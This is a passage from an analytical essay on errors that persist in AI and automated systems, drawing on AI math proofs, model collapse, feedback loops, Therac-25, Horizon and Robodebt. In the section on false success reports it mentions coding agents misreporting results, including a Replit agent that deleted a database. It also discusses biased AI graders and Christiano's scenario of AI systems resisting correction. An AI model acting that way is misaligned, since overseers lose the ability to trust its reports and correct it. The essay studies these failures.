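This correction was very fast, but the remaining errors may take longer to find. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors that could be serious. Finding them requires experts who are willing to look. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant and found that only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*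 (2026).

OpenAI's confidence in its model's proofs is not a reliable substitute for expert review. In February 2026, it published attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without experts. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that after experts read the attempts, OpenAI thought at least five were probably right but had to abandon one it had been confident about.

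### A report for the Australian government

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for the Australian government on a computer system that helps to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The government had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for the report. After the government published it, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it attributed a nonexistent book to a law professor at the same university, with a title outside her field. Rudge found as many as 20 errors, including an invented quotation from a court judgment.

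In October, about three months after publication, the government released a corrected version that disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee. The government said the report's recommendations had not changed, which may be reasonable. But Rudge caught the errors because he happened to know the professor's work, and a mistake in the reasoning behind a recommendation would not have stood out in the same way.

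### AI systems that find old errors

AI can also help find errors sooner. In January 2026 the maintainers of OpenSSL, the software that contained Heartbleed, announced twelve vulnerabilities, all found by the AI security company AISLE. At least one was more than 20 years old. Early the same year, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the web browser Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, notes that Anthropic later spent $100,000 having a newer model search for weaknesses in cryptography, and that the model found some.

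A single search reduces the number of latent errors only for a while. If it finds half of 720 errors, 360 remain, but the number will climb back towards 720 unless people keep searching. If regular searches cut the average delay before detection from 24 months to eight, the number stays at 240 even with triple the output.

People still have to read the reports and fix the bugs. In 2025, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the open-source project curl, fixed about 50 bugs that a researcher had found with AI tools. A few months later he stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws, because so many people were sending him worthless AI-written ones.

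AI systems find errors best when a program can confirm them, for example by crashing the software. There is no equivalent test for a mistaken assumption in a policy report.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

Lean's checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. It would reject an argument broken by a sign error, like the one in OpenAI's withdrawn manuscript.

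Programmers can prove things about software in the same way. CompCert is a program that translates code into machine instructions, and most of it has been proved to translate correctly. Yang and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and similar programs on huge numbers of randomly generated inputs and found more than 325 bugs overall. After about six years of computing time, they had found a few wrong translations in the unproved parts of CompCert but none in the proved part.

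Such proofs used to take experts years, and AI is making them much cheaper. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten open mathematical problems, all with Lean proofs. Willison puts the cost at less than $2,000 per problem, but notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it spent money on without solving.

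A proof covers only the properties that somebody stated. Suppose a programmer requires a sorting program to return a list in ascending order, but forgets to require that the list contain the original items. A program that always returns an empty list would meet the stated requirement. A proof that OpenSSL never read the wrong part of memory would have ruled out Heartbleed, but a proof that Log4j did what its designers intended would not have ruled out Log4Shell, because they intended it to look up addresses that appeared in the text it logged.

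noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a software company's blog post, explains that people reading a Lean proof also have to check for added assumptions and unfinished steps. They have to compare it with the written version too. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, but this means that the computer has not checked the argument that mathematicians are reading.

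A correct proof may also fall short of what its publisher claims for it, and a proof checker such as Lean cannot settle whether it does. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Peter Woit argues that OpenAI's work on the mathematics of particle physics falls short in this way. He says that outside reviewers mainly checked whether the Lean version agreed with the written claims. OpenAI described part of the work as completing the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics. Woit objects that this part has nothing to do with that theory because it leaves out the Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass.

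### When discovery comes too late

An undetected error becomes harder to correct as more work depends on it. OpenAI could easily withdraw its faulty manuscripts after a day, when it knew of only two others that relied on the same argument. A May 2025 study claiming that ChatGPT greatly improves students' learning had hundreds of citations when its publisher retracted it, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. Each paper that cited the study may need checking.

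Log4j was inside so many other products that many companies did not know they were using it. In 2022 a US government review board predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer, but anyone who finds one can replace it. Building on an error usually makes correction harder but still possible, unless people have also lost the evidence they would need to find the error.

Time can also run out because an error does its damage before anyone notices it. Suppose that each month a latent error has a chance d of discovery and a chance h of causing serious harm. The chance that the harm comes first is roughly

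h ÷ (h + d).

If a fault would take 24 months on average to be discovered and 240 to cause serious harm, the chance that it causes harm first is 1/11, or about 9 percent. An organisation that introduces ten such faults a month would suffer serious harm from about 11 of them a year, and one that introduces 30 a month would suffer it from about 33.

Harm usually reveals the fault that caused it, and people find many bugs this way. Society can survive the first harm from nearly all errors in ordinary code and research papers, but a few errors have no visible effect until they cause a disaster. For example, a laboratory might rely on an AI-written analysis that wrongly concludes that a modified virus cannot spread between people, and nobody would notice the mistake until the virus was already spreading.

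People can prevent some of these cases by refusing to act on a conclusion until someone has independently checked it. That is practical for a laboratory that makes a few such decisions a year. But the company that He and colleagues studied made an average of about 7,000 code changes a month, and by the end of the study period about a third of them received no review.

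## Errors that damage the evidence needed to detect them

A company that leaves a third of its code changes unreviewed can still check them for errors later. Other errors are harder to find because they change or remove the records a checker would use.

Suppose a shop's till adds up the day's sales wrongly. The owner can find the mistake by adding up the receipts. But if the till fails to record some sales, the receipts will still match the total. The till has no motive, but the owner is no better off than if a cashier had hidden those sales to pocket the money. Hiring an accountant to check the same receipts won't help. She needs separate evidence, such as a stock count.

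AI systems can also damage evidence without trying to. They can prevent people from seeing some outcomes, help bring about the outcomes they predict, pollute the data that later systems learn from, or misreport their own work.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a lender's model decides on 1,000 loan applications. It approves 800 people, 760 of whom repay, and rejects 200, 100 of whom would have repaid. The lender's records show the 95 percent repayment rate and the 40 defaults, but not the 100 wrongful rejections, because those applicants never had a loan to repay. A manager who studies the model's known mistakes will therefore see only reasons to make it stricter, and a stricter model will wrongly reject more people without the lender being able to tell.

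Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) studied this difficulty in bail decisions in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A label is a recorded outcome that a model can learn from. A court learns whether a defendant would return for his hearing only if the judge releases him. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the same decisions that people want to improve. Medicine has an older version of the problem, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to at least 1983. If doctors give a definitive test only to patients who look ill, they will miss the ill patients who look well and overestimate the share of cases they catch.

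The lender's 95 percent figure is accurate, so checking it again would not help. Its records show only that between 760 and 960 of the 1,000 applicants would have repaid. Handling a million more applications in the same way would leave the percentage just as uncertain. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows how to get exact figures by assuming that the records contain everything relevant to the decision and that every kind of applicant had some chance of acceptance. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) object that the second assumption is rarely reasonable, because people whom the decision-makers always screen out never appear in the data.

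### Predictions that shape their own evidence

Predictive policing programs use records of past crimes to decide where to send officers. But officers can discover crimes only in the places they visit, so each program's decisions affect the records it uses next.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied a simple model of this. Each day, a program sends one officer to one of two areas, with odds that match the number of crimes on record in each. Any crime the officer finds goes on the record. Suppose a visit turns up a crime 10 percent of the time in the first area and 11 percent of the time in the second. The officer should then spend about 52 percent of days in the second area. Instead, the program will eventually send the officer there every day. This happens because the records depend on visits as well as on crime:

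Recorded crimes = visits × chance of finding a crime on each visit

An area with more recorded crimes gets more visits, which add more crimes to its record. Even if two areas have the same crime rate, the program will settle on a split of visits between them that depends on the starting records and on luck.

With rates as close as 10 and 11 percent, the drift would be very slow. By a rough calculation, if each area began with 100 recorded crimes, the second would have about 70 percent of all records when its own total reached a million. But the drift can be much faster when the rates are further apart and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days of policing in Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use in two areas. The busier area should have received 56.7 percent of the police, but the model eventually sent all of them there. Also counting crimes that residents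 reported reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

These simulations show that a program can be badly wrong even if officers honestly and accurately record every crime they find, but they don't show that any real police force behaved this way.

In the policing model, the program changes the record of crime but not crime itself. A prediction can also change the outcome. Suppose a bank charges higher interest to borrowers it considers risky, and the higher payments make some of them default. For one group of borrowers,

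Actual default rate = 5% + 0.6 × predicted default rate.

If the bank predicts that 20 percent of a group of borrowers will default, 17 percent do. It retrains its model on this result and predicts 17 percent for the next group of similar borrowers. This time 15.2 percent default. After enough rounds, the prediction settles at 12.5 percent, which matches the actual default rate. The model now passes every test of accuracy. But only 5 percent would have defaulted if the bank had treated them as safe, so the prediction causes three fifths of the defaults.

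Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a model performatively stable if it looks like the best model on the data its own use produces. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model under certain conditions, including that the data do not react too strongly to the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data there "do not refute the optimality of the model". Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that accurate predictions are always possible in such settings but found that they are often undesirable.

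Accuracy is misleading only when a prediction helps to make itself true. Some predictions help to make themselves false instead, and these mistakes are easy to notice because the prediction fails. For example, if a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers will switch to it and fill it up.

### Models trained on model output

Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a dangerous reaction to a drug. A hospital trains a model on its patient records, uses the model to generate 1,000 artificial records, and trains a second model on those. Even if the first model has learned the right rate, there is about a 37 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of the artificial records includes the reaction. In that case, the second model will not learn about the reaction, and neither will a third model trained on the second's output. If the hospital has deleted the original records, it cannot detect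 the omission by comparing the second model with its training data.

*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) recounts a 2024 report by Shumailov and colleagues that models gradually lose information about the original data when each one learns from its predecessor's output, an effect called model collapse. In the simplest mathematical version, a bell curve is fitted to some data, and each later curve is fitted to new data drawn from the one before. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) explains that the curve eventually narrows to a single point. With samples of 100 and the simplest way of estimating the spread, the variance shrinks by an average of 1 percent each round, leaving about 13 percent on average after 200 rounds.

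But developers can keep the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) confirmed that models tended towards collapse when each generation's output replaced the real data. When they kept the real data and added each generation's output to it, the models did not collapse. They also proved that, for a simple type of model, adding data this way keeps the error below a fixed limit, however many generations follow.

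Researchers disagree about how reassuring this is. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, some think that accumulating data only delays collapse and that developers may need fresh real data for every generation. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1 percent artificial data can stop a model from improving. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a model's error can stop falling while staying below a limit.

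Other mathematical work suggests that a limited amount of real data can help a lot. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable in a version of the bell-curve model if artificial data replace all the real data, but finds that keeping even 1 percent of real data makes a fundamental difference. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) calculates that training remains stable if the ratio of human to artificial data is above a threshold. Developers can therefore probably avoid the worst outcome if they still have the human data and can tell which data are human.

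### False reports of success

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. It gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs these accidents from lawsuits and government records.

In July 1985, a radiation therapy machine in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped five seconds into a treatment, and its display read "no dose". The operator pressed a key to continue, which was normal practice because the machine often stopped for harmless reasons. She tried five times in all, and the display read "no dose" each time. A technician from the manufacturer later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, when a typical treatment was about 200.

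In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the machine's display showed that a patient had received only 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested, so she pressed the key to continue. Simulations later suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months later. The overdose was beyond the range of the ion chambers that the machine used to measure radiation, so it had in effect disabled the instruments that should have revealed it. The software gave no warning that the dose was out of range.

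After a second patient in Tyler received an overdose in April, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to recreate the accident. Leveson and Turner explain that the fault appeared only when somebody edited the prescription very quickly. Hager first measured about 804 rads, but realised that his ion chamber had also reached its limit. After adjusting his equipment, he measured over 4,000 rads. The manufacturer then measured 25,000.

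The Therac-25 produced the same fault whenever Hager typed fast enough, so he could keep improving his measurements until he understood the problem. A machine that was trying to hide the fault could have behaved properly while he was testing it.

A coding agent can also produce a false record without meaning to. For example, if its test program crashes before the first test, the agent may find no failed tests in the output and report that everything passed. The user would then have faulty software and a report that it works. Real agents have made false reports, including the Replit agent that deleted a database and some that Kirgis and colleagues studied. Training could make false reports more common. If people rate reports of success more highly without checking them, a model will learn to report success whether or not it has succeeded.

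A company might use another AI model to check the work, but the checker can be biased as well. Goel and colleagues found that AI graders tend to give higher scores to models similar to them. A grader may score an answer more highly because it resembles what the grader would have written, even if the grader doesn't recognise the similar model or want to help it.

Suppose a company compares two equally good models using a grader closely related to Model A, and the grader prefers Model A's answers 60 percent of the time. A score of 60 to 40 after 100 comparisons might be luck, but 600 to 400 after 1,000 looks like proof that Model A is better. More comparisons make the company more confident in this wrong conclusion.

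### When measured success drifts from real success

In the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes how a society could lose track of its mistakes. He observes that trial and error works best for goals that people can measure quickly. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live well. Machine learning lets people try far more strategies, so he expects it to widen the gap between what they measure and what they want.

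Suppose a city has 1,000 incidents of police misconduct each year, and 30 percent of them lead to a complaint, for a total of 300. Better training would cut misconduct by a fifth, and complaints to 240. A longer complaint form would leave misconduct unchanged but halve the share of incidents that people report, cutting complaints to 150. A program that tries both policies and keeps the one with fewer complaints will choose the longer form, even if it has no persistent goal and no information that the form hides misconduct. If someone later brings back the short form, complaints will double, and the correction will look like a failure.

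Christiano expects people to notice such problems for a while and improve their measures. But as the world becomes more complicated, they will have to hand over that job to AI systems too, and judge those systems by yet another measure. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, partly because they really will be getting richer for a time. He writes that millions of systems pursuing simple goals will eventually oppose, collectively, any large-scale attempt to fix the problem.

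This last step may not apply to systems without persistent goals. A LessWrong summary of the discussion about Christiano's post has a section headed *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*. Systems that act to protect their scores from reformers would be resisting correction. The earlier steps require only that people keep whatever scores well, so they could happen with much simpler systems.

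Christiano predicts that the drift will go this far but does not offer evidence that it will. People can also check a suspicious measure. Governments survey people about whether they have been victims of crime, including crimes they never reported to the police. A longer complaint form would not affect the answers to a similar survey about police misconduct, unless officials also started rewarding programs for improving the survey results.

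### What the remedies cost

The main remedies all involve collecting or keeping evidence that the error cannot affect.

The lender can find its wrongful rejections through a random audit. Suppose it approves 40 randomly chosen applicants from the 200 it would have rejected, and 20 of them default. If each default costs £2,000 and each repaid loan earns £300, the audit costs £34,000. The lender can then estimate the share of the 200 who would have repaid to within about 15 percentage points. It also gets its first repayment records for these applicants, which it can use to improve the model.

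A court cannot release a random sample of the defendants it considers dangerous. But some judges are more lenient than others, so researchers can study defendants whom a lenient judge released and a strict one would have detained. This method works best when courts assign cases to judges at random, and it provides no evidence about defendants whom every judge would detain.

To find out whether a prediction is causing what it predicts, people need to observe some outcomes that the prediction did not influence. The bank could charge a random group of borrowers its standard interest rate, whatever the model predicts, and would then discover that only 5 percent of them default. The bank would give up the extra interest from this group, and it would also have lost money on the loans if the borrowers had been risky after all.

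Police could similarly send some patrols to random places. Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the records instead. If 90 percent of patrols go to one area, the program ignores 90 percent of the crimes that officers discover there and 10 percent of those they discover in the other. In the simulations, this brought the program close to the right split of patrols. But with a 90/10 split, if both areas have the same crime rate, the program ignores 82 percent of the crimes that officers discover. The method also can't recover information about an area that nobody patrols.

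Preserving original human data protects against model collapse. Storage is cheap, but old data contain nothing about later events, and new human data become harder to identify as AI-written text spreads. *Context Collapse* recommends filtering out AI-written text by its source, which is much easier if people label the text when they create it.

Detecting false reports requires a check that does not depend on the system's own account. For a coding agent, a separate program can run the tests and store the results where the agent cannot change them. For an AI grader, people can grade a sample of the same answers, though this is slow and expensive.

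The Therac-25's predecessor, the Therac-20, shows how well an independent check can work. It contained the same software error, but nobody received an overdose because separate circuits prevented the beam from turning on when the settings were wrong. A physicist at the University of Chicago discovered the error in the Therac-20 only because fuses kept blowing, sometimes three times a week, whenever new students used the machine.

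The manufacturer relied more on software in the Therac-25 and left out some of this hardware. Leveson and Turner note that companies were increasingly deciding that such backups were not worth the expense. In *The Therac-25*, written thirty years after the accidents, Leveson adds that software often controls the remaining hardware backups, so they may fail along with the system they are supposed to check.

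Independent evidence also does not help if people withhold or ignore it. In September 1985, a consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate sensor to check the position of the Therac-25's turntable, which moved the correct equipment into the path of the beam. Canadian regulators asked for a similar check in November. The manufacturer did not install one at the time, and four more patients received overdoses.

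## Institutions that defended faulty systems, from Horizon to Robodebt

The Therac-25's manufacturer was slow to act on warnings about the machine. The British Post Office spent about twenty years denying faults in its accounting software, and prosecuted people using false figures. The software had no goals and did nothing to protect itself, but when a system's owners defend it, its faults can last just as long as if the system defended itself.

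### How Horizon created false shortfalls

Horizon is the system that Post Office branches use to record sales and keep accounts. The Post Office began installing it in 1999 and bought it from the technology company Fujitsu. Most branches are small businesses that postmasters run under contract. Postmasters regularly counted their cash and stock and compared the total with Horizon's figure. If their total was lower, the Post Office usually made them pay the difference.

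A fault at Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015 shows how the figure could be wrong. A member of staff recorded the arrival of £8,000 in cash, but the screen did not move on, so she pressed Enter again. Each press recorded the same £8,000 again. After four presses, Horizon showed £32,000, so the branch seemed to have lost £24,000. Fujitsu then found 112 similar cases at 88 branches over five years. Staff had corrected most of them one at a time, but nobody had fixed the cause.

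Other postmasters never found out why their accounts were short. Some covered the shortfalls with their savings. Others signed accounts they knew were wrong so that they could open the next day, and the Post Office prosecuted them for false accounting. Innocent people pleaded guilty, and each plea made Horizon look more reliable. The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report (2025) explains that many faced charges of both theft and false accounting, and that their lawyers would have told them a theft conviction probably meant prison, while admitting to false accounting probably didn't.

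Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who leads the Inquiry, estimates that courts across the UK convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon. About 236 went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. Thousands of other postmasters lost their contracts or paid for losses that never happened. Families say that Horizon drove 13 of their relatives to suicide. Williams had no power to decide whether it did, but he considers it a real possibility.

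### What the Post Office and Fujitsu knew

Some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show losses that had not occurred, and postmasters began complaining almost as soon as they received it. Williams found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, also knew or should have known. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

In August 2010 an internal Post Office report explained why an independent review of Horizon would be risky. The Post Office would have to disclose the review in court, and any sign that it doubted its own system could halt current prosecutions and raise questions about past ones, so its past convictions gave it a reason not to check whether the people convicted were guilty.

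Three years later, a barrister advised the Post Office that Fujitsu's expert witness had known about faults and failed to tell the courts. The Post Office soon stopped bringing these cases, but the people it had already convicted did not see the advice until 2020. Computer Weekly's *Post Office investigators saw subpostmasters as enemies and thats what they became* covers another report from 2013, which described a more basic problem: the investigators who were supposed to find out what had happened to the money regarded the postmasters as enemies.

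The Post Office kept defending Horizon after people had died. Martin Griffiths, whom it had falsely accused of stealing £100,000, took his own life in 2013. NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide* reports evidence that the Post Office paid his widow £140,000 in stages, had her sign a non-disclosure agreement and arranged for a media lawyer to protect its reputation.

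### The presumption that computers work

Until April 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, thought this requirement was impractical, and Parliament repealed it while the Post Office was installing Horizon. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working unless somebody produces evidence that it wasn't, in which case the prosecution has to prove that the record is reliable.

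This is reasonable when a speeding driver wants to question every component of the camera, but it was disastrous for postmasters because the evidence of faults was in Fujitsu's files. A postmaster could tell the court that the figure was wrong but usually could not show why.

The presumption also makes it easy to misjudge probability. Suppose 14,000 branches balance their accounts every month, Horizon shows a large false shortfall once in 5,000 times, and staff steal a large sum equally often. (These rates are invented.) That makes about 34 false shortfalls and 34 thefts a year. Horizon will be correct 99.98 percent of the time, but half of the people the Post Office investigates will be innocent, and a court that hears only that the system nearly always works will convict them too.

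The presumption still applied in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to change it. The ministry was interested in software that produces evidence, such as an accounting system, not in ordinary digital records such as photographs and text messages.

### Exoneration and redress

The magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven postmasters in 2009, and the campaigner Alan Bates and others formed an alliance the same year. The group had grown to about 555 by the time it took the Post Office to the High Court. After losing the first judgment in March 2019, the Post Office asked the judge to step down, but he refused.

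In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its second version also had many faults. He found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. He compared the Post Office's defence of Horizon to maintaining that the earth is flat. The Post Office agreed to pay the group £58 million, but most of this went on legal costs.

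The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021. Most of the others still stood in January 2024, when a television drama about Bates made the scandal a national issue. Within five months, Parliament passed a law that overturned hundreds of convictions at once. The law left out the roughly 100 postmasters whom the government's benefits department had prosecuted with help from the Post Office. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the department is still reviewing their cases.

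In October 2025 Railton, the Post Office's chair, said in *We apologise unreservedly* that redress totalling more than £1.2 billion had been paid to 9,100 people. Williams had found serious delays in the payments, and some claimants died before receiving theirs.

Nobody has yet faced trial for the way the Post Office and Fujitsu behaved. By May 2026 police had questioned 13 of 53 people of interest, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. They hoped to send files to prosecutors in early 2028, but warned that it could take up to five years longer without more staff. They are also waiting for the rest of the Inquiry's report, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams says he will publish the other five volumes together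 because readers need to consider most of them side by side.

The remaining volumes may also be less reassuring about the current software. Williams had assumed that the version in use since 2017 was much more reliable, but evidence from Fujitsu and postmasters has made him less sure.

### How Robodebt invented income

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover welfare payments from people it had supposedly overpaid. It began with trials in 2015 and ended in stages from November 2019. The method was simple enough that its designers could have checked it by hand.

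Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office recorded what employers paid people over longer periods, often a whole year. To get fortnightly figures, Robodebt's software divided each total evenly among the fortnights it covered.

Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 between July and December, or A$1,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job, claims benefit from January to June and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. The software spreads her A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights of the financial year:

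13,000 ÷ 26 = A$500 a fortnight.

She now appears to have hidden A$500 of income in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefit. Under a simplified income test, people can earn A$100 a fortnight before losing benefit, and lose 50 cents for every dollar above that. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total. With the scheme's 10 percent penalty, she gets a bill for A$2,860, although she owes nothing.

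Averaging is accurate only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Austaxpolicy cites official figures from 2014 showing that pay varied between pay periods for about 53 percent of casual workers. It also quotes a person who worked full time for six months and then studied, and whom the scheme treated much like the woman in the example.

For years before Robodebt, officials compared tax and benefit records to decide whom to investigate. They checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and contacted employers if necessary. Under Robodebt they sent 20,000 letters a week. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission into the scheme, explains in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) that recipients now had to prove they owed nothing.

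People often could not document their past earnings. In its letters, the department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, though it had told people on its own website to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. In the 2015 trials, only about 40 percent of people made contact, and anyone who didn't could get a debt based on averaging. By late January 2017, the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had been through the online system.

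### Five years of legal warnings

Lawyers warned the government about averaging before the scheme began, and other people kept warning it:

- Late 2014: Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law.
- February 2015: Officials told ministers that Parliament would have to change the law. By 3 March their formal proposal said that it wouldn't. The proposal did not mention averaging, and it falsely claimed that the government would assess income in the same way as before.
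- January 2017: Newspapers were full of people with false debts. Ministers attacked the critics, and the department obtained new advice from one of its own lawyers, who supported averaging "as a last resort" without citing any law.
- July 2017: The barrister Peter Hanks told a legal conference that averaging was unlawful. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts that a government lawyer in the audience sent a summary to the head of the department running the scheme. The same month, a senior tax official asked that department to stop using the tax office's data unless it could give assurances about how it was using them.
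- August 2018: An outside law firm wrote in a draft opinion that the law did not allow averaging. The department left it as a draft and took no action.
- September 2019: The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaging could not prove a debt by itself. The government stopped relying on it alone two months later.

Tribunals had also cancelled individual debts because averaging did not prove that the person owed the money. The department applied each ruling only to the person concerned and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunals did not publish these rulings, so other people could not easily learn from them. When a woman named Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping the case would end before a judge ruled on the method.

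When somebody complains, an official finds the error and the debt disappears. This fixes only the errors that people have the time, knowledge and confidence to challenge, and it keeps the cause out of court, though from the outside it looks like correction.

In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel another A$1.751 billion of debts. The total, nearly A$2.5 billion, was more than the A$1.7 billion the government had expected to save with the whole package of measures that included Robodebt. The New Daily (2023) puts the 2020 class action settlement at A$1.2 billion, though most of this was refunds and cancelled debts rather than compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

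Holding individuals to account has been slower. In 2024 an official investigation found that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct. The national anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate six people whom Holmes had referred to it, but agreed to do so in 2025.

Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* describes income apportionment, a practice older than Robodebt in which officials also averaged income, sometimes unlawfully. When they could not tell exactly when somebody had earned money, they spread it across two or more benefit fortnights.

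### The Dutch and Michigan cases

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back their childcare benefits, often because of small mistakes in their paperwork. A self-learning program helped choose whom to check, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The software was only part of the problem, because officials and courts also read the law as requiring parents who had broken a minor rule to repay the full amount.

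In 2017 one of the authority's legal advisers wrote that it had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Managers set her memo aside. Journalists and members of parliament kept asking questions. A parliamentary committee condemned the authority in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. MiDAS spread workers' quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, as Robodebt later did with fortnights. If somebody did not answer an online questionnaire about the resulting mismatch, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud with no human involvement. The penalty was four times the supposed overpayment. The state later reviewed 22,427 of these automatic decisions and found that 93 percent were wrong.

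| | First warning | Official acknowledgement | System stopped or corrected | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 1999, from Fujitsu staff | December 2019, in the High Court | Post Office prosecutions ended in 2013; later versions of Horizon are still in use | Over £1.2 billion by October 2025 |
| Robodebt | Late 2014, from government lawyers | November 2019 | November 2019 | Refunds from 2020; more compensation agreed in 2025 |
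| Dutch childcare benefits | By 2017, from a legal adviser and the national ombudsman | 2019–2020 | 2019–2020 | At least €30,000 for each recognised victim, from 2021 |
| MiDAS | By April 2015, in a federal lawsuit | 2016–2017 | Fully automatic fraud findings ended in 2015 | About $21 million in refunds by 2017; $20 million settlement in 2022 |

### Why organisations defend faulty systems

The Post Office's 2010 report shows how liability can make an organisation less and less willing to correct an error. Suppose a faulty system does £1 million of damage a month, and its owner must pay for all of it once the fault becomes public. A manager expects to leave in two years and thinks outsiders have a 20 percent chance of proving the fault before then.

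If she admits the fault after three months, it will cost £3 million. If she denies it, the bill could reach £27 million by the time she leaves, so the expected cost is up to 0.2 × 27, or £5.4 million, and admitting it is cheaper. But if the fault is still being denied after five years, admitting it will cost £60 million, while two more years of denial have an expected cost of at most 0.2 × 84, or £16.8 million. A manager who cares only about costs during her own time in the job will then deny it.

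The chess program hid its fault for much the same reason. Here the software has no persistent goals, but its owner does, such as saving money and protecting its own reputation, and correcting the software threatens them.

Many people in these organisations probably made no such calculation. Some believed in the system because it had been expensive or because a minister was already counting on the savings. Others had no reason to think about the fault because correcting it wasn't their job. Deference to computers also made the fault easier to overlook. An investigator who trusts Horizon assumes that a shortfall is missing money and suspects someone of taking it, rather than considering that Horizon's figures might be wrong.

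The people who knew the figures were wrong had little power to prove it. Postmasters worked alone in separate branches, and welfare recipients often couldn't afford a lawyer. Holmes observes that politicians had encouraged the public to see benefit claimants as cheats, although the evidence showed very little fraud. When a system accuses people who are already distrusted, their denials are easily dismissed as what a guilty person would say.

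*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) argues that people can lose control without an AI gaining any. It defines control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires people to sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. In the Horizon case, postmasters and some engineers noticed the errors from the start, but the people who could have intervened had reasons to decide that there were no errors.

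### What the delays mean for second chances

Premise (2) of the second-chances argument is that people will notice and fix mistakes that nothing protects. These cases are consistent with it, because people were protecting the mistakes. But they show that the premise applies less often than it seems to, since people can protect an AI system's errors even when the system has no persistent goals.

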